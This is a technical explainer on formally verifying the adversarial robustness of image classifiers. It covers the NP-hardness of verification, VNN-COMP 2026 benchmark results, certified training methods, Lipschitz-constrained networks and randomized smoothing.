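On networks with random weights and two inputs, the doubly non-negative relaxation matched the exact answer in all but two instances. The faster solver found the relaxation's true minimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's shape. Whether the relaxation is as tight on larger, trained networks is an open question.

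Semidefinite methods have a less encouraging record on image classifiers. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with SDP-FO, a verifier based on the standard semidefinite relaxation. SDP-FO takes two to three hours on a GPU for a single rival class. On the MNIST classifier with a radius of 0.3, it had a certified accuracy of 43.4% and needed more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN reached 70.5% in 21 seconds. A semidefinite bound can be much tighter than a linear one, but a GPU can work through millions of linear cases in the time it takes to compute a single semidefinite bound.

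## How far exact verification scales

A GPU can bound half a million cases in a few minutes, but each unstable neuron can double the number of cases. Complexity theory explains why no known method avoids this growth on all networks, but only for the worst case. The practical limits for image classifiers therefore have to be measured in experiments, and the yearly verification competition is the largest source of comparable results.

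### A logical formula as a network

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In verification, the problem is whether a counterexample exists, and checking one takes only one run of the network. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

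3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or", as in "a or b or not c". Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test problems by Edoardo Manino that encodes 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two outputs. The version below follows the same plan but adds the two outputs into a single margin, which makes it an ordinary local robustness question.

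Each variable becomes an input $x_i$ between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The region is therefore a box of L-infinity radius 0.5 around a uniformly grey "image" whose values are all 0.5. For each clause $j$, let $t_j$ be the sum of its three literals, where "not c" counts as $1 - c$. One ReLU per clause detects whether the clause is false:

$$C_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - t_j)$$

For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, $C_j$ is 1 if all three literals are false and 0 otherwise. But at the grey image every $t_j$ is 1.5 and every $C_j$ is 0, even if the formula contradicts itself. Two more ReLUs per variable penalise such in-between values:

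$$B_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.5)$$

$B_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The margin adds everything up:

$$m(x) = \sum_i B_i + \sum_j C_j - 0.5$$

If some assignment satisfies the formula, all the terms are 0 at that assignment and the margin is −0.5, so it is a counterexample. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere, because rounding each value of any input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that makes some clause $j$ false. The clause's three literals therefore all round to 0, and their sum $t_j$ is at most $\sum_i B_i$ (assuming that they involve three different variables). Then $C_j \ge 1 - \sum_i B_i$, so the $B$ and $C$ terms add up to at least 1.

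A verifier that always finished in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is also in NP, which makes it NP-complete. Guessing whether each ReLU is on or off leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues had argued earlier that one could guess the counterexample itself, but that argument needs a limit on how many digits the counterexample has. According to *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), the original encoding of 3-SAT was also flawed because it allowed fractional solutions that match no true-or-false assignment. The paper repairs both proofs and extends membership in NP to networks with any piecewise linear activation function. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the theorem for a logical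 language about ReLU networks, whose statements it translates into linear arithmetic.

NP-completeness doesn't make every instance hard. Manino's set has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables, and four of the competing tools solved all 100. The others had more trouble with the unsatisfiable half. NNV, for example, found all 50 counterexamples but completed none of the 50 proofs. A satisfying assignment is a short certificate that the label can change, but no known form of certificate is short for every robust network.

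### Approximate bounds are hard too

The lowest margin in this construction is either −0.5 or at least 0.5, so even a method that only approximated any network's lowest margin could solve 3-SAT, provided its error stayed below 0.5. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a more general theorem that deciding reachability within an error tolerance is NP-complete for any Lipschitz-continuous activation function, meaning one whose slope never exceeds a fixed limit.

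Methods such as CROWN run in polynomial time because they guarantee only that their bound does not exceed the true minimum, not that it is close to it. According to the same paper, verification is even harder for quantized networks, which use low-precision numbers, as real devices do. The problem is PSPACE-hard for properties that refer to individual bits, and researchers believe that PSPACE contains problems much harder than those in NP.

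### What $2^n$ cases mean in practice

A real computer cannot guess the on/off pattern, so with $n$ unstable neurons it may have to solve a linear program for each of up to $2^n$ patterns, which for 300 neurons is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) gives this exponential growth as the reason for adding a mode to NNV that samples the network's outputs. This mode can handle much larger networks, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

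Branch and bound usually examines far fewer cases, because a positive bound settles a case without splitting its remaining neurons. If every branch closes after at most $d$ splits, there are at most $2^d$ cases. In the comparison above, β-CROWN examined 510,000 cases per property, which is roughly $2^{19}$, the number produced by 19 splits in a row. A computer 100 times faster would allow only six or seven more splits in the same time. A tighter bound that closes each branch seven splits earlier would save about as much time, if it takes no longer to compute.

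The number of unstable neurons also depends on how somebody writes the network down. If a neuron is always on and its total $z$ ranges over an interval containing $c$, then

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - z) + c$$

The right-hand side has two unstable neurons and computes the same thing. A program called ReluSplitter uses this kind of rewriting to generate harder test problems from old ones. The ReluSplitter set in the 2026 competition mixes original and rewritten networks. The two best tools still solved all 120 instances, while PyRAT solved 94.

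### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

The triangle is the smallest convex region around a ReLU's graph, so no convex relaxation that treats each neuron separately can be tighter. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested how much this matters by solving the linear program over all the triangles to optimality for MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. The results were not much better than those of faster methods, and a wide gap remained between what the relaxation could prove and what attacks could disprove.

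The 3-SAT network is an extreme case because the relaxation gives a lowest margin of −0.5 for every formula, satisfiable or not. This happens because, at $x_i = 0.5$, the triangle for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.5)$ allows an output of 0.25, which makes $B_i$ zero. Tighter ranges would not help, because all these neurons are in the first layer and their ranges are already exact.

Multi-neuron constraints overcome this limit by restricting which combinations of values several neurons can take. The cutting plane $p - q \le 0.5$ from the previous section is an example. As the pixel in that example moves from −1 to 1, the pair $(p, q)$ moves in straight lines from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) and then to (1, 0.5). The smallest convex region containing this path is the triangle with those three corners, and the cutting plane gives one of its edges. A linear function on the triangle reaches its minimum at a corner,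 and all three corners lie on the path, so the constraints for the three edges give the exact minimum of any linear margin over these two neurons.

Multi-neuron constraints are hard to scale because $k$ neurons can have $2^k$ joint on/off patterns, so tools can only handle small groups or a selection of useful inequalities. MN-BaB, which combines these constraints with branch and bound, came second in the 2022 competition (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). Multi-neuron constraints cannot remove the difficulty altogether, since a relaxation that was exact for every network and solvable in polynomial time would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

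### The 2026 competition

In VNN-COMP 2026, an instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Research groups propose sets of instances, called benchmarks, and the organisers run every tool. The rules limit the total time for one benchmark to six hours, or about 100 seconds per image for a benchmark of 200 images. Teams choose between rented machines of equal cost. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and one A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory, and the other three ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

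The regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so benchmarks with more instances did not count for more. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 out of 2,400 points and solved 3,164 instances (94%). This percentage is a poor estimate of its solve rate on image classifiers, because almost a third of the instances involved small sentence classifiers with 128 hidden neurons each.

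The table gives the best result on each image benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, except one on vision transformers, whose scores need separate discussion. Where a benchmark states no limit per image, the time shown is the total divided by the number of instances.

| Networks | Allowed change | Time per image | Proofs | Counter-examples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 1/255 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 of 200 |
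| Tiny ImageNet ResNet | 1/255 | 100 s | 139 | 39 | 22 of 200 |
| Certifiably trained networks | 1/255 to 8/255 | 360 s | 27 | 11 | 22 of 60 |
| VGG-16 | one pixel to all pixels | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 of 18 |
| Binarized traffic-sign networks | 1 to 15 levels | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 of 45 |
| Small fully connected networks (CORA) | not stated | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 of 180 |
| Indoor objects (MetaRoom) | small camera movement | 209 s | 93 | 6 | 1 of 100 |
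| Digits with a learned shear distortion | range of distortions | 300 s | 64 | 8 | 0 of 72 |

α,β-CROWN had or shared the best result in every row except Tiny ImageNet, where a tool called Vibecheck found one more counterexample. ResNets are convolutional networks in which some connections skip layers, and CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

The road-sign networks are the only ones in the table with no robustness proofs. They are *binarized*, meaning that most of their weights and activations are either −1 or 1. Their activation function jumps from one value to the other at zero, so a linear relaxation has to cover the whole jump whenever a neuron is unstable. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. It is unknown whether the other nine instances are robust.

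### The size of the VGG-16 perturbations

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters and 13.6 million neurons. Each input is a photograph with 150,528 colour values. Some properties let a single pixel change, and the 2026 description includes others that let every value change. In 2022, the largest property let about 95,000 values change, because the program that read the property files could not handle more.

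Neither competition report gives the radius, so we can't compare this result with the others. Any correctly classified image without a tie for the top score is robust at a small enough radius, so the "all pixels" property could be easy or very hard to prove. The single-pixel properties are easier than the size of the network suggests. Each neuron in the first layer depends on a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, and there are 64 neurons at each position, so one pixel can affect at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. The others are constant and need no relaxation. The 18 proofs are good evidence that verifiers can compute useful bounds through a network of this size, but they don't establish that VGG-16 is robust at 1/255.

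### Selection, radius and training

A tool's solve rate on a benchmark can be much higher than the network's certified accuracy, because the benchmark's images are selected. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both ResNet benchmarks and removed every image that CROWN alone could verify, to make the problems harder. It also removed most of the images for which an attack succeeded. For the Tiny ImageNet network, Müller and colleagues report an ordinary accuracy of 35.04%, an accuracy under attack of 21.85% and a certified accuracy with CROWN of 13.51%. Most of the benchmark's images therefore come from the 8% of test images that withstood the attack but that CROWN could not verify. The best tool proved 139 of the 161 benchmark images for which it found no counterexample. If it can prove the same share of that 8%, the network's certified accuracy is about 21%, compared with a solve rate of 89%.

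For the certifiably trained networks, by contrast, selection makes the tools look worse. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University first ran α,β-CROWN, the eventual winner, on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with 1,000 seconds per image. He then chose ten images per network, including three on which the tool had run out of time. α,β-CROWN had therefore already failed to settle 18 of the 60 instances with almost three times the competition's time limit, although it had settled about 95% of the images in the full test sets.

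Most of the stated radii are also small. A change of 1/255 is a single colour level, which no human would notice. The MetaRoom benchmark's 99% solve rate is for camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. As the radius grows, a typical image goes from easy to prove, through a hard range, to easy to attack. One CIFAR-10 benchmark in the 2022 competition targeted the hard range by using a radius for each image between the largest at which an attack failed and the smallest at which a linear relaxation failed. Benchmark designers can therefore raise or lower a solve rate considerably by changing only the radius.

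Training matters at least as much. The ResNets' developers combined adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, with a method that rewards narrow bounds. Müller and colleagues report that adversarial training alone produced "unverifiable models". Training only for narrow bounds produced networks that were easy to verify with interval bounds but had low accuracy. The published solve rates are for networks trained with the combined method, and they don't carry over to a network trained only for accuracy.

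Outside the competition, Bosman, Berger and colleagues studied how the critical radius, the perturbation size at which an image stops being robust, varies across a dataset. Here too, complete verification needed so much computation for some of the CIFAR and road-sign networks that it limited the precision of the results.

### Vibecheck

Vibecheck came second in the regular track with 2,278.6 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, and call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from a person's instructions. It combines known techniques (bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes) with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that its developers call "maybe new". It solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers marked none of its answers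 as incorrect.

Bak's group also entered nnenum, an older verifier it developed over several years. nnenum came sixth of seven in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and eleventh of thirteen in 2026, with 489.3 points. It runs without a GPU and entered about half as many benchmarks, so programming skill alone doesn't explain the gap. Still, building a competitive verifier used to take a research group years. Bak helps organise the competition, but all the tools ran on the same terms, and the organisers have published the evaluation platform, so anyone can repeat the runs.

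### Which networks are within reach

With one GPU and 100 seconds per image, complete verifiers can settle most images at a radius of 1/255 for ResNets with up to about 290,000 ReLUs, if the networks were trained with provability in mind. At 2/255 and 8/255, the evidence comes from seven-layer convolutional networks with certified training. Most images for these networks take less than 1,000 seconds each, but verification doesn't finish for a small share. The networks trained for 8/255 left fewer images unsettled than those trained for 2/255, so a larger radius is not always harder to verify when the network is trained for it. None of the image benchmarks above includes a proof that a large network with ordinary training is robust to changes to all pixels at a stated radius.

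The number of parameters is a weak predictor of whether verification succeeds. The CORA networks have seven hidden layers of 250 neurons and at most 1.1 million parameters, yet 28 of their 180 instances remained unsolved, while VGG-16, with over 100 times as many parameters, had no unsolved instances. The time limits and properties differed, but two of the ResNets from 2022 are more comparable because they have the same number of ReLUs and the same mixture of training methods. The larger has nearly twice as many parameters, yet CROWN proved robustness for 72% of the images that withstood attack on it, compared with 53% on the smaller one.

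The number of parameters mainly determines how long it takes to bound one case. The number of cases depends on how many unstable neurons the verifier has to split before every bound is positive. A smaller perturbation radius leaves fewer neurons unstable, and a larger true margin lets looser bounds succeed. Developers can also train a network to have fewer unstable neurons and larger margins before anyone runs a verifier.

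## Training networks so that their robustness can be proved

The ordinary training loss does not reward a positive margin around the training images or tight verifier bounds on that margin. Developers can add either goal to the loss.

### Why adversarially trained networks resist proof

Adversarial training trains a network on the worst input that an attack finds around each training image. Later attacks succeed much less often, but verifiers can prove little more about the network. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer convolutional network, CNN-7, this way on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity radius of 8/255. It classified 73.55% of clean test images correctly, and 41.99% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first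 ten test images and could not prove the network robust on any of them. Ten images are a small sample, but the result was the same for four other adversarially trained networks, including a digit classifier that withstood the attacks on 98.97% of images.

The earlier example margin, $0.6 - p + 2q$, shows how a network can be robust and still hard to verify. Its true minimum is 0.1, so no attack can succeed, but its interval bound is −0.4. Adversarial training targets the true minimum, because that is what an attack finds, and its loss has no term that would raise the interval bound. In a deep network, the gap between the two grows from layer to layer, and branch and bound has to split too many unstable neurons to close it.

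### The interval-bound loss

*Certified training* includes the verifier's bound in the loss. The ideal loss for robustness would be the highest loss anywhere in the region, but computing it exactly is as hard as complete verification. Two approximations enclose it:

$$L_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \max_{\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x), y\big) \;\le\; L_{\text{ver}}$$

The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on the input the attack found. The verified loss $L_{\text{ver}}$ is the loss the network would have if its margin over each rival class equaled the verifier's lower bound. With two classes, the usual loss for a margin $m$ is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, so the example has an adversarial loss of 0.64 and a verified loss of 0.91.

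Most methods compute the verified loss with interval bounds, which are differentiable and take little compute. The radius starts at zero and increases gradually, because training is unstable otherwise.

But interval training makes a network less sensitive to its input than robustness requires. In the example, replacing the weight on $p$ with an adjustable number $a$ between 0 and 2 makes the margin $0.6 - a\,p + 2q$. The true minimum is $0.6 - 0.5a$, so the label is safe for any $a$ below 1.2. The interval bound combines the highest $p$ with the lowest $q$ to give $0.6 - a$, which is positive only for $a$ below 0.6. Interval training therefore rules out half of the robust values of $a$.

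The same thing happens throughout a real network, where every weight widens a neuron's interval, even if two weights would cancel in any actual computation. Training therefore shrinks the weights, and the network loses some of its ability to tell classes apart, a problem called over-regularisation. For CNN-7 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues list a standard accuracy of 67.49% with interval training, compared with 88.67% with adversarial training. At 8/255, the figures are 48.51% and 73.55%.

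It is unclear how much of this loss is unavoidable. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites a theorem that networks certifiable with intervals are universal approximators, which suggests that accurate ones exist but training does not produce them. It also cites a proof that interval certification has fundamental limits.

### Mixing the two losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, reduced over-regularisation with a simple weighted average, which they called MTL-IBP:

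$$L_{\text{MTL}} = (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{ver}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ (unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN) ranges from 0 (adversarial training) to 1 (interval training). Standard accuracy falls steadily as $\alpha$ increases. Certified accuracy can rise at first, as more proofs succeed, and then fall as the network becomes over-regularised. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs near $\alpha = 0.5$ for a radius of 8/255, and between 0.001 and 0.01 for 2/255.

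The best weight is much smaller at 2/255 than at 8/255 because branch and bound can make up for loose bounds at 2/255. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that branch and bound raised the certified accuracy of the original MTL-IBP networks from 51.35% to 63.24% at 2/255. At 8/255, the increase was only from 34.64% to 35.44%, so a single bound already proved nearly all the provable images.

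The mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier produces them after training, whatever loss the developers used.

Other recent methods combine the same components differently. SABR computes intervals over a small box around the attacked input instead of over the whole perturbation region. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the label in the adversarial part of the loss with the class probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network assigns to the clean image.

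Kaulen and colleagues gave four methods the same tuning budget and found less progress than the literature suggests. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the newer method MTL-IBP reached 54.18% standard and 35.27% certified accuracy, compared with 50.98% and 35.35% for plain interval training. At smaller radii, the newer methods do improve on interval training; SABR tends to have higher standard accuracy and MTL-IBP higher certified accuracy. Most published figures are somewhat inflated because researchers commonly choose training settings using results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, the trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy were almost always worse.

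### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

According to Melis and colleagues, training on linear relaxations consistently gives worse networks than training on intervals. One would expect the opposite, because CROWN's linear bounds are usually tighter than intervals and so should cause less over-regularisation. Melis and colleagues cite Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

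A common version of CROWN gives a neuron's lower line a slope of 1 if the neuron's range extends further above zero than below it, and 0 otherwise. This rule makes the lower bound on the margin discontinuous in the example if $q$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - t)$, where $t$ is a parameter that training adjusts. If $t$ is just above zero, the slope is 0 and the bound is −0.4. If $t$ is just below zero, the slope is 1 and the bound drops to about −1.4, although the network has hardly changed. The interval bound is −0.4 in both cases. Gradient descent relies on small steps in the parameters having small effects, so these jumps can send it in the wrong direction.

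Tighter bounds seem to hurt mainly at large perturbation radii. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and a tighter CROWN bound for the output. With careful tuning at a radius of 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues got 76.33% standard and 60.94% certified accuracy from it, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% from intervals alone. At 8/255, the best settings reduced the weight of the CROWN bound almost to zero by the end of the schedule.

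De Palma and colleagues also tested the assumption that a training loss should match the true worst-case loss as closely as possible. They estimated the worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per rival class on 100 images. The training losses closest to this estimate did not necessarily produce the best networks. At 2/255 the best networks came from losses above the estimate, and at 8/255 from losses below it.

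### Six MTL-IBP networks

The six certifiably trained networks in the 2026 verification competition show what MTL-IBP can achieve with current tuning. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the full test sets, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column is calculated from the other three and gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly but for which a counterexample exists.

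| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard | Certified | Timed out | Correct but not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
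| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

At 2/255, the wide network has higher standard accuracy than the narrower one but almost six points less certified accuracy. Either network could still be more robust, because the wide network's true robust accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61% and the narrower network's lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. At 8/255, there are too few timeouts to matter much, and the extra width brought almost no improvement.

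Settling the remaining images by raising the time limit takes a lot of computation. When Kaulen and colleagues reduced the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds for their own MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, the total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, and the comparison between networks did not change. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that can be verified quickly instead of increasing the time limit to collect a few more proofs.

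### Networks with Lipschitz constant 1

A different approach builds the guarantee into the architecture, so no verifier has to search for a proof. A function has *Lipschitz constant* $K$ if its output never moves more than $K$ times as far as its input. Suppose the function from a network's input pixels to its output scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the L2 norm.

The margin over a rival class $j$ is $f_y - f_j$. This is the dot product of the score list with a vector $u$ that has 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, so the length of $u$ is $\sqrt{2}$. If the pixels change by $\delta$, the scores change by some vector $s$ that is no longer than $\delta$. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the change in the margin satisfies

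$$|u \cdot s| \;\le\; \|u\|_2\, \|s\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\, \|\delta\|_2$$

The label therefore cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;<\; \frac{f_y(x_0) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x_0)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the stop-sign classifier from the first section had a Lipschitz constant of 1, its margin of 1.8 would give a certified L2 radius of 1.27. That radius covers a change of 2.9 levels to all 12,288 colour values at once. As Brau and colleagues point out, such a certificate requires only a single run of the network, so there are no timeouts.

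It is hard to keep a network's Lipschitz constant at 1 without making the network useless. The constant is at most the product of the layers' constants, but this product can be far above the true value. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. Layers with *orthogonal* weight matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect their input and preserve every length.

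Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. Many earlier methods constructed orthogonal matrices from unconstrained parameters, which took a lot of computation. LipNeXt instead updates an orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation. A few terms of a power series approximate the rotation well, and a correction after each pass through the training data removes the accumulated error. Hu and colleagues also proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves lengths only if it shifts the image, with or without flipping its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions and moves information across the image by shifting some channels by one position.

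The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, the strongest Lipschitz network of 2025, on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three L2 radii.

| Network | Generated training images | Standard | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
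| LipNeXt | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Extra training images from a generative model improved certified accuracy more than the new architecture did. On ImageNet, LipNeXt reached 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255. BRONet trained with generated images had already certified 40.7%, so the gain at this radius is small. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt reached 41.0% standard and 22.4% certified accuracy, while the earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison certified 14.2%. Even a radius of 1 is a small change to a large photograph. Spread evenly over 150,528 colour values, it changes each by about two thirds of a level on the 0–255 scale.

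These results can be compared roughly with those for L-infinity. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an L2 radius of 108/255 covers every L-infinity change of up to 1.9 levels. LipNeXt's 55.8% is therefore nearly comparable with the 66.04% that MTL-IBP achieved at 2 levels. Fewer images are proved robust for LipNeXt, but its standard accuracy is nine points higher, partly because of its extra data. Covering 8 levels would require an L2 radius of 443/255, four times the largest in the table.

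A network can also have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the L-infinity norm. Changing each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ then changes each class score by at most $\epsilon$, so the prediction is provably robust if the top score leads by more than $2\epsilon$. SortNet, which works this way, reached 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest certified accuracy at that radius in Melis and colleagues' comparison. But its certified accuracy was well below that of networks trained with mixed losses at 2/255 (56.94%) and on Tiny ImageNet (18.18%).

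### Loose proofs and real weakness

Networks without certificates do much better under attack. For CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained network that Wang and others published in 2023. The current record is probably higher, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a network by Bartoldson first on the public leaderboard and one by Wang fifth. The best certified accuracy at this radius is 35.84% for a ReLU network and 40.39% for SortNet.

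Melis and colleagues gave the adversarially trained teacher and the certifiably trained student the same CNN-7 architecture, so their data can be used to divide this gap into parts.

| Dataset and radius | Teacher, standard | Teacher, under attack | Student, standard | Student, under attack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
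| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

At 8/255, the gap between 70.69% and 35.84% is about 35 points. Loose proofs for the student account for at most 0.85 points, because attacks succeed on nearly every image that the verifier cannot certify. Certified training accounts for another 5.3 points, because it left the student less robust under attack than the teacher. The remaining 28.7 points separate the small teacher from the network in *Auto-ART*, which differs in size and training. A perfect verifier would therefore hardly reduce the gap, since almost all of it is real weakness in the certified network. Loose proofs account for more at 2/255, up to 3.3 points for the student and up to 14.33 for the wide MTL-IBP network.

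The true robust accuracy of the adversarially trained networks remains unknown. The teacher's could be close to 41.99% at 8/255 or well below it, and the same uncertainty applies to the 70.69% figure.

Certified training also lowers standard accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found that adversarial training alone lowers accuracy by 4.8 to 7.8 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Certified training lowered the student's accuracy by another 20 points at that radius, 9 at 2/255 and less than one on handwritten digits. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in *VanillaBench* classifies 99.44% of images correctly, compared with 57% for the CNN-7 certified at 8/255. Few applications could tolerate that many errors in exchange for a proof.

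Larger networks account for much of the progress in adversarial training, but widening CNN-7 did not raise its certified accuracy at 8/255. LipNeXt does improve with size, but only for L2 changes, and developers must train it from scratch. Randomized smoothing can provide L2 certificates for large existing classifiers without changing their architecture, but the certificates have a small probability of error.

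## Randomized smoothing: probabilistic certificates for large classifiers

Randomized smoothing uses only a network's outputs, whereas verifiers and Lipschitz networks depend on the details of the network's computation. Lecuyer and others proposed it as a certified defence, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that most later work uses.

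### The smoothed classifier

Let $f$ be any image classifier, called the base classifier. Make many copies of an image $x$ and add noise $\eta$ to each, drawing the change to every colour value independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give a noisy copy:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

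The certificate covers $g$, not the network $f$ inside it. A tiny change to the image may still change $f$'s output, so running $f$ once without noise gives no guarantee. $g$'s vote is more stable because the distributions of noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so most copies of one could equally have come from the other.

### Why the vote cannot flip

Suppose $f$ labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies "stop", with $p$ above one half. An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Since we know nothing else about $f$, we must assume the arrangement of labels that loses the most "stop" votes. The proof uses an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, to show that in this worst case a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$ separates "stop" from the other labels, with "stop"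 on the side that the cloud is moving away from.

Along the direction of $\delta$, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional normal distribution. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal draw is below $z$, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)$ is about 2. For a share $p$ of the cloud to lie on the "stop" side, the boundary must be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from the original image. The attack uses up $\|\delta\|_2$ of that distance, which leaves a "stop" share of

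$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2$ is smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The formula is tight, because a classifier with that flat boundary would produce the same votes and change its label just beyond $R$. Certifying a larger radius with the same noise therefore requires information about $f$ beyond its votes.

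The theorem also holds regardless of how $f$ was trained. Certificates remain valid even if $f$ was trained on poisoned data, although the poisoning can shrink their radii. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies the same smoothing argument to noise in the training labels.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure first classifies 100 noisy copies to pick a candidate class. It then draws $n$ = 100,000 fresh copies and counts the votes $k$ for that class. (Counting the first batch again would favour whichever class had been lucky in it.) From $k$ it computes a lower confidence bound $\underline{p}$, the value at which $k$ or more votes would have a probability of only $\alpha$:

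$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, \underline{p}^{\,i}\,(1 - \underline{p})^{n-i} = \alpha$$

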